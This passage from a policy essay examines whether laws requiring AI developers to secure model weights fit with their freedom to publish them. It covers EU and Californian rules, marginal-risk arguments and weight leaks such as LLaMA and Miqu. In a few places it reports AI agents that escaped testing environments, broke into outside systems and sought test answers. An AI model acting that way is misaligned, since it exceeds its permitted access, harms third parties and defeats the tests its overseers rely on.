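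Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He gave no reason specific to open weights or security. The list of signatories left out Meta, the best-known American publisher of open weights, and the Chinese companies that now publish the strongest open models. These companies must still comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they put on the EU market, but they have not promised to follow Measures 4.2 and 5.1. The Commission would therefore have to show that a dangerous release broke the Act itself.

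### Enforcement so far

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes to them and restrict access to them. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Companies that build on a model can also complain to the AI Office about its developer's cybersecurity, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

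The office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

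Two incidents that summer made the questions more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission could use that power to remove a published model from European download sites, but not from people's computers.

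The AI Office found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient, and by October it had sent both companies requests about the incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) also reports that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. One difficulty may be that the Act mainly governs models on the EU market, while the OpenAI agent escaped during testing. The same doubt affects weight security, because a company that trains a very capable model for its own use in California and never offers it in Europe can argue that Article 55 does not require it to secure the weights.

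*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred and how they have changed their security in response. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to go beyond information requests and, if necessary, use fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The exemption in Commitment 6 also depends on self-declaration, because each developer decides whether its own model is inferior to an open one.

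## Is it consistent to protect weights that may lawfully be published?

A duty to secure weights is consistent with a freedom to publish them while a developer is still judging whether release is safe, or when a thief would gain something that publication would not give to everyone. The two are harder to reconcile when the main danger is misuse by large numbers of people, because publication gives the weights to far more of them than a theft would. The freedom to publish then has to be justified by benefits that outweigh the harm, or by evidence that the release adds little to what people can already do.

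### The charge of inconsistency

The charge has three premises:

1. The duty to secure weights exists because harm follows when dangerous people get them.
2. Publication gives the weights to everyone, including those people.
3. A law that punishes a developer for carelessly allowing a result, but lets the developer bring about the same result on purpose, has no single aim.

If the premises hold, lawmakers should either drop the duty or restrict publication, but the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other, so people with opposite views of open models can both use it. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, thinks securing weights is futile, and cites earlier attempts to control Unix source code, cryptography and copied music and films. The comparison with music is weak, because record companies sold songs to millions of people before anyone copied them, whereas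 unreleased weights sit in a few data centres. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, makes a better comparison, with the private keys behind internet encryption. Billions of people rely on those keys every day, and their owners routinely keep them secret. He accepts that many models should be open and that strong security is expensive, but expects that some weights will always be worth protecting.

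The US government's voluntary safety review of AI models apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that it should cover them. When he wrote in August, Meta was planning to publish Muse Spark 1.2, and the closed Muse Spark 1.1 had recently broken into an outside company's systems during a test. He saw no reason to exempt the newer model from the same rigorous testing because Meta planned to give its weights away. *The Open Weight Paradox* similarly criticizes export rules that control weights but exempt published ones.

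MacCarthy's point is stronger for testing than for preventing theft. Testing can reduce harm whether or not the developer publishes the model, but a security duty can achieve little after publication. It is harder to explain why the law should protect the weights before publication if the developer is free to give them away.

### Protecting a decision

A pharmacy locks up its strong painkillers even though it dispenses them every day. Few people find this inconsistent, because the lock stops anyone from taking them without a prescription. A security duty can similarly protect the weights while the developer tests the model, and afterwards if the tests go badly.

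Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) take roughly this view in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND report that set out the five security levels. They want the decision to publish a model to depend on whether its risks justify controlling access to it. Some companies have written such decisions into their rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarises a version of Meta's framework under which the company may release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards, must not release a high-risk one, and must stop developing a critical-risk one. Meta could still finish a high-risk model and keep it unreleased, but a thief who took the weights would undo that decision.

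Publication cannot be undone, so keeping weights secret also leaves the developer more options. If the weights leak while the developer is still undecided, it loses the choice of whether to publish. This is a good reason to guard weights until the developer knows enough to decide, although researchers and businesses go without the model in the meantime.

The argument depends on someone properly assessing the model, and often nobody does. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation practices they looked for, and most met none. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, developers alone decide whether to release a model, and they have no shared standards for doing so.

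How well the argument works therefore depends on the law. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the security duty protects an assessment that can prevent release, because signatories may release a model only if they find the risks acceptable. California's SB 53 sets no such condition, so although securing the weights still gives a careful developer time to think, a careless one can usually ignore its own findings and publish.

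### What a thief gains that the public does not

Someone who steals a model before it goes on sale has it when almost nobody else does. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee considers this one of the better reasons for a state to attempt a theft. If the model speeds up AI research, a lagging country could use the stolen copy to catch up. He sees much less value in stealing a model already on the market. The thief could not match the developer's prices, and other states would pay little for the weights if open models were only a couple of months behind.

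Publication removes this exclusive advantage, because rivals get the weights on the same day. But the advantage was never very large for a model that people can already use online. The thief mainly escapes the company's filters, logs and suspensions, and publication would let everyone escape them.

Theft and publication also help different people. Breaking into a well-guarded company usually takes a state, a large criminal group or an insider. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publishing research makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. Weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford to train a model. The paper warns against thinking only of the most capable attackers, since a state may be able to do the research anyway while many less capable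 wrongdoers cannot. A government therefore has some reason to fear theft more if it worries mostly about foreign intelligence services, but it should fear publication more if it worries about extortion gangs and lone terrorists.

When weights are published, defenders get them too, which does not happen when they are stolen. In a July 2026 open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies asked the US government to avoid what they considered premature restrictions on open models. The letter had 25 signatories at first (ComplexDiscovery, *Open Weights, Open Questions*) and 235 by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that outsiders may be unable to detect when a closed model fails, and that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers.

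Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered that the opposite was at least as likely. His company sells closed models, but he stressed that it did not want a ban on open ones. In biology, for example, he said a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while preparing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted developers to test both open and closed models for such dangers before release instead of assuming the answer.

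The comparison with open-source software, where many volunteers find and repair flaws, does not settle this disagreement. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Heather Frase of Georgetown University said that faulty open-source software mostly put at risk the people who had installed it. With published weights, the likely victims are other people, such as the targets of an identity theft scam, who may never have heard of the model or downloaded it to prepare.

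A thief may also take versions that the developer never meant to release, such as a more capable model or one that does not refuse requests. Guarding these versions can still be useful when the developer is free to publish another, but how useful depends on how much they differ from it.

Security also prevents tampering, which causes harm that publication would not. Nevo and colleagues leave tampering out of their analysis but consider preventing it an important part of security. A duty to prevent tampering is consistent with a right to publish, because a developer who shares a model has not agreed to let strangers alter the copy it runs.

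### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Weak security leaves a 10% chance that someone steals a model's weights, and strong security cuts the chance to 2%. A theft would do 500 units of harm during the thief's six-month head start, which ends when an equally capable model becomes public. Strong security costs 10 units.

With weak security, the expected harm from theft is 10% of 500, or 50 units. With strong security, it is 2% of 500, or 10 units. The duty therefore prevents 40 units of expected harm, and subtracting its cost of 10 units leaves a net benefit of 30.

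Now suppose the developer will certainly publish the weights in one month. If harm is proportional to the length of the head start, a theft today does only a sixth as much harm, about 83 units. Strong security prevents 8% of that, which is under 7 units, and still costs 10, so the duty is no longer worthwhile. With these numbers, the duty breaks even when release is six weeks away.

| Situation | Harm if a theft happens | Harm prevented | Net value after costs |
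|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month head start | 500 | 40 | 30 |
| Certain release in one month | 83 | 6.7 | −3.3 |
| Even chance of release in one month, otherwise a six-month head start | 292 | 23.3 | 13.3 |
| Certain release in one month, plus 50 units of harm from tampering | 133 | 10.7 | 0.7 |

In the third row, the developer has not finished its tests and might still keep the model private. Security is well worth its cost because it protects that choice, even though release may be only weeks away. In the fourth row, the intruder also tampers with the model, which does a further 50 units of harm whatever the release date, just enough to make the duty worthwhile again.

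Six months is a plausible head start. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open one, within the range of the measurements cited earlier. With Raschka's shorter gap of about three months, the duty would prevent half as much harm, 20 units, and would still be worth 10.

Whether strong security is worth its cost before an early release depends on how that cost arises. A company that has to build new defences pays most of the 10 units at the start, as the example assumes. If the cost builds up evenly over six months, one month of security costs less than 2 units, well below the 6.7 units of harm it prevents. But a theft may also be less likely in one month than in six. If strong security cuts the risk by only a sixth as much, it prevents just over 1 unit of harm, slightly less than it costs. In practice, a company that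 already has strong security for its other models can protect one more cheaply, so it has little reason to relax its security a few weeks before a launch.

### Where the charge succeeds

The example assumes that the harm comes from the thief's head start, which publication ends. Suppose instead that the 500 units of harm come from criminals using the model to attack people, and that a thief would sell them copies. If the developer publishes on the first day, the same criminals get the weights for free, and so do others the thief would never have reached. The harm is then certain and at least 500 units, compared with an expected 50 from theft under weak security.

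A law looks inconsistent if it makes a developer spend 10 units to prevent 40 units of expected harm from theft, but allows it to cause 500 by publishing. The inconsistency remains even if the security duty is meant to protect the developer's decision about whether to publish, when the developer already knows that its model will cause this much harm and may publish it anyway. The thief's lack of permission doesn't remove the inconsistency either, because the victims suffer just as much when the developer gives permission.

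The benefits of publication can resolve the inconsistency. Suppose publication does 500 units of harm but brings 600 units of benefit to researchers, businesses and people who want control over their own software, for a net gain of 100. A theft does the same 500 units of harm but brings almost none of the benefits, because the thief does not share the weights with hospitals and universities. A law that aims both to limit harm and to preserve the benefits of openness can therefore sensibly forbid theft and allow publication.

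Lawmakers who rely on this argument must believe that the benefits of publishing exceed the harm, and that developers will usually publish only when that is so. The second belief is doubtful, since a developer may gain customers and reputation from a release while strangers bear the harm. If lawmakers can defend neither belief, they can still make the argument from marginal risk, which is that the release adds little harm because people can already do much the same things without it.

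### What marginal risk measures

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk of deliberate misuse they bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model that gives accurate information about dangerous viruses adds little danger if the same information is on Wikipedia. The 25 authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI, all of which publish or promote open models.

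Their method has six steps. An analyst first names a specific threat and the people likely to carry it out, then works out how much of this harm already happens and which defences already exist. The analyst next examines the evidence that open models increase the harm, asks how easily society could defend itself against the increase, and states the assumptions and uncertainties behind the answer.

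Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models differs by threat. It was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use open models as well. It was considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but open image models fine-tuned for the purpose let people without any skill produce them, often on a phone or laptop.

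The February 2024 finding about software flaws depends on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That assumption now needs checking, because an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete study may still be right. On its own, though, it does not show that open models have increased the risk. Policymakers need to distinguish a lack of good evidence for a danger from evidence that the danger is small.

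By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. OpenAI used this approach before publishing its gpt-oss models that year. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the company gave more weight than in earlier releases to the harm a model would add, because it could do little to intervene after publication. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models, including three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which it tested as published, without first retraining them for misuse. A determined attacker could have made those models more dangerous, so the comparison may have overstated the harm gpt-oss would add.

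### Problems with marginal risk

Marginal risk depends on the baseline it is measured against. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 conference paper, separates a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently say which they use. Against the second baseline, every new model can look safe because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total risk climbs to a level nobody would have accepted at the start.

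*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that risk could grow exponentially if every developer compares its release only with earlier ones, a practice it calls a "slippery slope". The criticism applies to open-weight releases in particular, because a company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be too dangerous, while a published model stays in the baseline for later comparisons permanently.

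An exchange on an online forum shows how misleading a small marginal risk figure can be. The post *Marginal risk is BS* argues that developers can keep their marginal risk low by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. A reader replied with an invented case in which three companies are each 80% likely to build a system that could kill everyone, and the first to succeed has only a 10% chance of making it safe. The overall chance of catastrophe is 89% with all three companies and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. By the standard of marginal risk, the third company looks almost harmless, although it is doing the same thing as the other two.

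Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six leading companies considered their rivals' models when assessing marginal risk. A company might therefore weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. The researchers doubt that companies can judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards accurately when they struggle to assess their own. They also find the practice unusual. A regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because another airline had a worse safety record.

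The comparison with airlines is fair for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. It is less fair for an attack by a terrorist who needs only one capable model and can already download it. In that case a second model may add very little risk, and a law based on the opposite assumption imposes burdens without making anyone safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead, but that a moving one may lead to "risk creep".

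A comparison made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get round a model's safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. Two and a half years after Kapoor and colleagues asked for better evidence, most of it is still missing. According to the framework, most evaluations still do not compare open models systematically with existing alternatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

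To get around the problem of the moving baseline, Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This would exclude the common argument that publication does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. The advice suits lawmakers even better, because one company cannot control what its rivals publish, but a law applies to all the companies within its reach. A legislature can compare a world in which they may all publish such models with one in which none of them may, although foreign developers will limit the difference it can make.

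Even where marginal risk is low, it is an awkward defence of the two rules together. If publishing a model adds little danger because people can already download something better, then stealing it also adds little danger, which removes most of the reason for requiring security. The EU's Code accordingly exempts models inferior to one that is already public. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework similarly let the company adjust its security if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker protection, according to Williams and colleagues. A legislature that relies on low marginal risk should therefore either include such an exemption or justify the security duty by the threat of tampering and the theft of stronger private versions. The argument from benefits avoids this problem because it can justify publishing a model that would be dangerous in a thief's hands.

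### Trade secrets

Trade secret law already combines protection from theft with freedom to publish. In both the United States and the European Union, information counts as a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is secret and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A drinks company can sue someone who steals its recipe, but it can also publish the recipe itself. Once it does, the protection ends, much as a security duty ends when a developer publishes its weights.

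The two rules are consistent in trade secret law because the secret belongs to the company. If the company is careless, it loses its own money, and nobody fines it. A security duty, however, binds the developer for the sake of other people. Nevo and colleagues distinguish between the commercial reason for guarding weights, which has always existed, and the newer concern for national security and the public. Trade secret law explains why a developer may give away its own investment, but not why it should be free to expose others to a danger that it is legally required to guard against.

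### Disclosing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often warn its maker privately, wait for a repair and then publish the details. They have good reason to keep the flaw secret until it is repaired, and publishing it afterwards helps users and other programmers. This practice is a closer match for a duty to secure weights, because both concern the safety of other people and in both the secrecy is temporary.

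Shevlane and Dafoe explain that the practice works for software because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then carry the repair to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw on their own, so keeping quiet about it offers little lasting protection. AI models often exploit something much harder to repair. The paper describes criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. They relied on people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can remove.

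In 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that the delay was futile. One of them complained that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing them. But that month gives the software's maker time to prepare a fix, and nobody could prepare a similar fix for people's tendency to believe convincing fake text.

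The comparison works best for models that are good at finding software flaws. A developer could give such a model to the people who maintain important programs, wait while they fix the flaws, and then publish the weights. Strong security would stop attackers from getting the model before the fixes were ready. The US government's NTIA discussed staged release in its 2024 report, and the EU's Code allows for it. For biological weapons, a few months of preparation would achieve much less. Shevlane and Dafoe note that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, so publishing details of how to make one may help attackers without helping defenders much.

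### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu was about whether to publish a dangerous discovery. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands told a conference that his team had altered the virus so that it spread among ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo had similar results. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* reports that the US government had funded both projects and that the teams had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

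The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers, and in December the board voted unanimously against publishing them in full. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the board's main reason was that the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board wanted the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts the chair's explanation that people with a legitimate need should still be able to get those details. The board could only advise and had no legal power over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

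The plan lasted about three months. In February 2012, after a meeting at the World Health Organization, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The board then reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One of them, Ken Berns, also cited the lack of a good international system for passing the missing details to the people who needed them, and said that no agency wanted to run one. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May.

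The dispute supports the idea that secrecy can keep a decision about publication open. The journals held the papers back while experts weighed the risks, and the experts could change their minds because nobody had yet published the details. If a hacker had posted the drafts in November 2011, the board would have had nothing left to decide. The outcome also points to a difficulty with sharing weights only with trusted researchers, since somebody has to choose them and run the system.

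The two cases differ in other ways. Fouchier and Kawaoka faced an outside review before publication, which most developers of open-weight models do not. The journals could also have removed a few paragraphs and kept the rest, whereas a developer cannot simply cut one dangerous ability out of a finished model. A published paper describes how to make a virus, but the virus itself stays locked in a freezer, and a reader needs a laboratory, materials and considerable skill to produce it. A developer that publishes its weights releases the model itself, ready to run.

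## When is a disclosure a release, and when is it a leak?

A disclosure is a release if the developer decided to give the weights to the public, and a leak if they got out without its authorisation. California's SB 53 protects "unreleased" weights but does not define the word. The security duty in the EU's Code of Practice lasts until the public can download the weights, and the Code does not specify who must have put them online. The two tests usually give the same result, but they can differ after a leak, when the public has weights that the developer never meant to publish.

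### Meta's LLaMA, 2023

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that researchers had to request access and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case, according to CyberScoop. Those it approved received the weights themselves, 65 billion of them in the largest model.

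A week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the anonymous message board 4chan that let anyone download the whole package. BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so Meta had no central copy to take down. The source presumably had approved access. Users soon put more copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. One person asked Meta, on the company's GitHub page, to add the BitTorrent link.

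In a letter published on 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on technology and the law, asked Mark Zuckerberg to explain what had happened (US Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and wrote that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, which safeguards were supposed to stop the model from spreading, and whether Meta had considered keeping the weights and giving researchers online access.

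The senators accepted that open models can help research, competition and safety, but they thought Meta had barely considered misuse. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. After three months, the actual misuse the senators could cite was mild, such as people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles.

VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reports that open-source experts saw the letter as a threat to their community. Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Meta deliberately published the weights of later Llama models. Willison's *Introducing Llama 3.1* notes that with that model, released in July 2024, Meta also began letting people use the model's outputs to improve other models.

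The senators had good reason to say that Meta should have foreseen the spread of the files. But even if Meta was careless, the spread was still a leak, because the company had not authorised anyone to repost them.

### The Mistral leak, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. On one benchmark the model came close to GPT-4, then the strongest model available. It used the same prompt format as the French company Mistral's models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model.

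They had some reason to, because an authorised Mistral release the previous month had looked much like a leak to outsiders. Mistral launched its Mixtral 8x7B model by tweeting a bare BitTorrent link and, according to Willison, did not publish an explanation until three days later, in *Mixtral of experts*.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 and, in his words, distributed it "quite openly". The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help identify a file. It was also quantised, meaning that its weights were stored as shorter, less precise numbers so that it could run on weaker computers. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand the copy's removal.

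### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

The best-known security failures at AI companies since then did not involve stolen weights. In March 2026, a wrong setting in Anthropic's content management system exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including drafts about an unreleased model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a step change in reasoning*. A group of outsiders later gained access to that model, Mythos. TechYes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg, reports that they guessed its online location with help from one member's contract work and from data exposed in a breach at another company. There is no report that they copied its weights. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a test.

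The largest reported losses came through distillation, which needs only a model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six China-based companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

Somebody may still have stolen weights without the public hearing about it. KQED noted in July that no law in force required AI developers to disclose such failures publicly. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois define a reportable incident exactly as California does, so a company usually has no duty in any of the three states to report a theft that has hurt nobody. Signatories of the EU Code must report a theft to the AI Office but don't have to tell the public.

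### Applying the two tests

In each of the six cases below, the company is large enough to need a security framework under SB 53 and has signed the EU Code. Its model is better than anything the public can already download, so the Code's exemption for inferior models does not initially apply. Both sets of rules cover few companies, so the direct burden of redrafting them would fall much more on large companies that publish weights, such as Meta, than on universities or hobbyists.

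A leak does not by itself put a company in breach. A company violates SB 53 if it fails to follow its published security practices. The Code requires enough protection to keep the risk of theft acceptable, but a skilled attacker can sometimes defeat protection that meets this standard.

| Case | Has the company breached its security duty? | Duty afterwards under SB 53 | Duty afterwards under the EU Code |
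|---|---|---|---|
| An employee uploads the weights a day early | Only if its protections fell short | Probably continues until the planned release | Ends with the upload |
| Licensed researchers repost the weights | Depends on its framework under SB 53; probably yes under the Code | Probably continues | Ends with the repost |
| The company publishes a small model trained on a guarded one's outputs | No | Continues for the guarded model | Continues unless the small model is better |
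| It publishes a safety-trained version and keeps one without refusals | No | Continues for the private version | Very probably continues for the private version |
| It publishes after a theft | Not by publishing, but perhaps by allowing the theft | Ends with publication | Ends with publication |
| It publishes to save the cost of security | No | Ends with publication | Ends with publication |

### An employee uploads the weights a day early

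A company plans to publish a model on Tuesday, and on Monday an employee uploads the weights to a public website. Something similar apparently happened to Meta. GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the largest Llama 3.1 model, a file of almost 820 gigabytes, appeared on Hugging Face by accident before its release. OpenAI had a smaller slip in 2025, when developers spotted pages for its gpt-oss models on accounts that featured OpenAI staff, according to TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. The developers found names and a configuration file, but no usable weights.

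The Monday upload is a leak because the company had authorised publication only from Tuesday. SB 53 expressly covers transfers by "internal" parties, and the Code counts "accidental model leakage" as an insider threat, so both apply even if the employee mistook the date. The company has violated SB 53 if, for example, its framework requires two people to approve every transfer but one employee could make this one alone.

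Under the Code, the duty to secure that file ends on Monday, because the public can download it from then on. SB 53 is less clear. "Release" ordinarily means publication by the developer, not by a thief. But lawmakers sometimes use the word for leaks too. The Code refers to "unauthorised releases", and the first draft of SB 1047 to "inadvertent release". A company could therefore argue that leaked weights are no longer "unreleased" under SB 53. This is the weaker reading, because it would let a company escape the duty by failing to carry it out.

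If the launch goes ahead on Tuesday, the disagreement lasts only a day. But suppose the company removes the file within an hour, before anyone downloads it, and cancels the launch because a late test has gone badly. Read literally, the Code's duty has still ended and nothing in the text revives it, although the remaining copies are worth guarding again. On the better reading of SB 53, its duty continues, which is the more sensible result.

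One drafting change would end the duty to secure weights when the developer publishes them under a dated decision that identifies the exact file and the release time. The decision could identify the file by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. Signatories must already describe to the AI Office how they decided to put a model on the market, so most of this record exists. The burden on open developers would be small, and they could still announce a model with just a link, because the record need not be public. A clerical error might cast doubt on a genuine release, so the law should accept other evidence of the decision if the record is missing or wrong.

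### Licensed researchers repost the weights

Suppose Meta shared a new frontier model today only with approved researchers, as it did with LLaMA. Meta might not have to publish a report on the model, because California's SB 53 excludes sharing from its definition of "deploy" if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The weights would still be unreleased, both in the ordinary sense and under the Code, because the public could not get them.

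The security duty would therefore continue after Meta had sent out the files, and it would be hard to meet under the Code because a developer can hardly extend the required device register and copying alerts to other people's computers. Researchers could instead work on the developer's own servers. Without such an arrangement, LLaMA-style sharing would probably breach the Code before anyone reposted the files. Under SB 53, the answer depends on what the company promises in its framework about outside recipients, which may be very little.

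Once a recipient reposts the weights, the Code's duty ends, and the same doubt arises under SB 53 as with the early upload. A developer that knows about a leak and asks only for credit, as Mensch did after the Mistral leak, may have accepted it as a release, but SB 53 has no rule on whether acceptance counts. A recorded decision would settle this too, because the company could sign one to adopt the leak as a release.

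One careless researcher's repost could also end the security duty for every competing signatory with a weaker model, because the Code's exemption for inferior models counts leaked models as downloadable too.

Neither text specifies how many people must have access, or how easy approval must be, before that access counts as public. A company that approves everyone who fills in a form has effectively published its model.

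A drafting change could define weights as released once the developer offers them to anyone without individual approval. A developer that shares them more narrowly would have to bind recipients to suitable security terms. It could also watermark each copy, which is cheap and may help to trace a leak. The burden would fall partly on research groups, many of which cannot afford well-guarded machines. Some developers might stop sharing weights with selected researchers and offer only online access, while others might publish straight away.

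SB 1047 took another approach and covered "foreseeably public" sharing as well. This fits the senators' complaint about LLaMA and would work in a rule on when developers may release a model. It would work badly as a test for when a security duty ends, because the developer with the least careful recipients would be free of the duty soonest.

### A small model trained on a guarded one's outputs

A common way to make an open model is for a company to keep its best model private, train a much smaller one on the private model's answers (distillation), and publish the smaller model's weights. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI trained both open-weight models using large-scale distillation.

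The company has not breached its duties, because the large model's weights have not left its servers and the small model has different weights. Both duties continue because the large model is still unreleased under SB 53 and the public still cannot download it. The Code's duty would end only if the small model were better than the large one, which is possible if the large one is old.

The small model may not be a frontier model under SB 53. The act counts the computing used for the original training run and for later changes to "a preceding foundation model". It does not say whether this includes the computing used to produce the training examples or to train the model that wrote them. The natural reading is that the count for a small model trained from scratch on another model's answers starts at zero.

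Both laws therefore protect the weights file, not the model's abilities. A company can give away much of what a guarded model can do without breaching its security duty, and the six companies in the US agencies' warning could take such abilities without obtaining any weights.

This distinction is difficult to draw in cases like the leaked Mistral model. Quantising had changed the model's numbers, but everyone still treated it as a leaked copy, and somebody soon made an unquantised version from it. Quantising starts from the original weights, whereas distillation can work from a model's answers alone. Developers also use weights and answers together, for instance by cutting parts out of a large model and retraining the rest on the original's answers. Neither text defines when the result stops being the original model.

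The law could treat a file as a copy or version of a guarded model if someone computed it from that model's weights, and as a new model if they used only its outputs. Open developers would need to record how they made each model, which most do anyway. A stricter rule that also covered outputs would be a heavy burden on them. In 2024, Willison called using models to improve other models a crucial technique, and he welcomed Meta's decision to allow it.

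### A safety-trained version and one without refusals

A company might publish a model that refuses dangerous requests and keep private a version that answers them. The published weights no longer need protection, but SB 53 still requires the company to follow its security practices for the private weights because they are unreleased.

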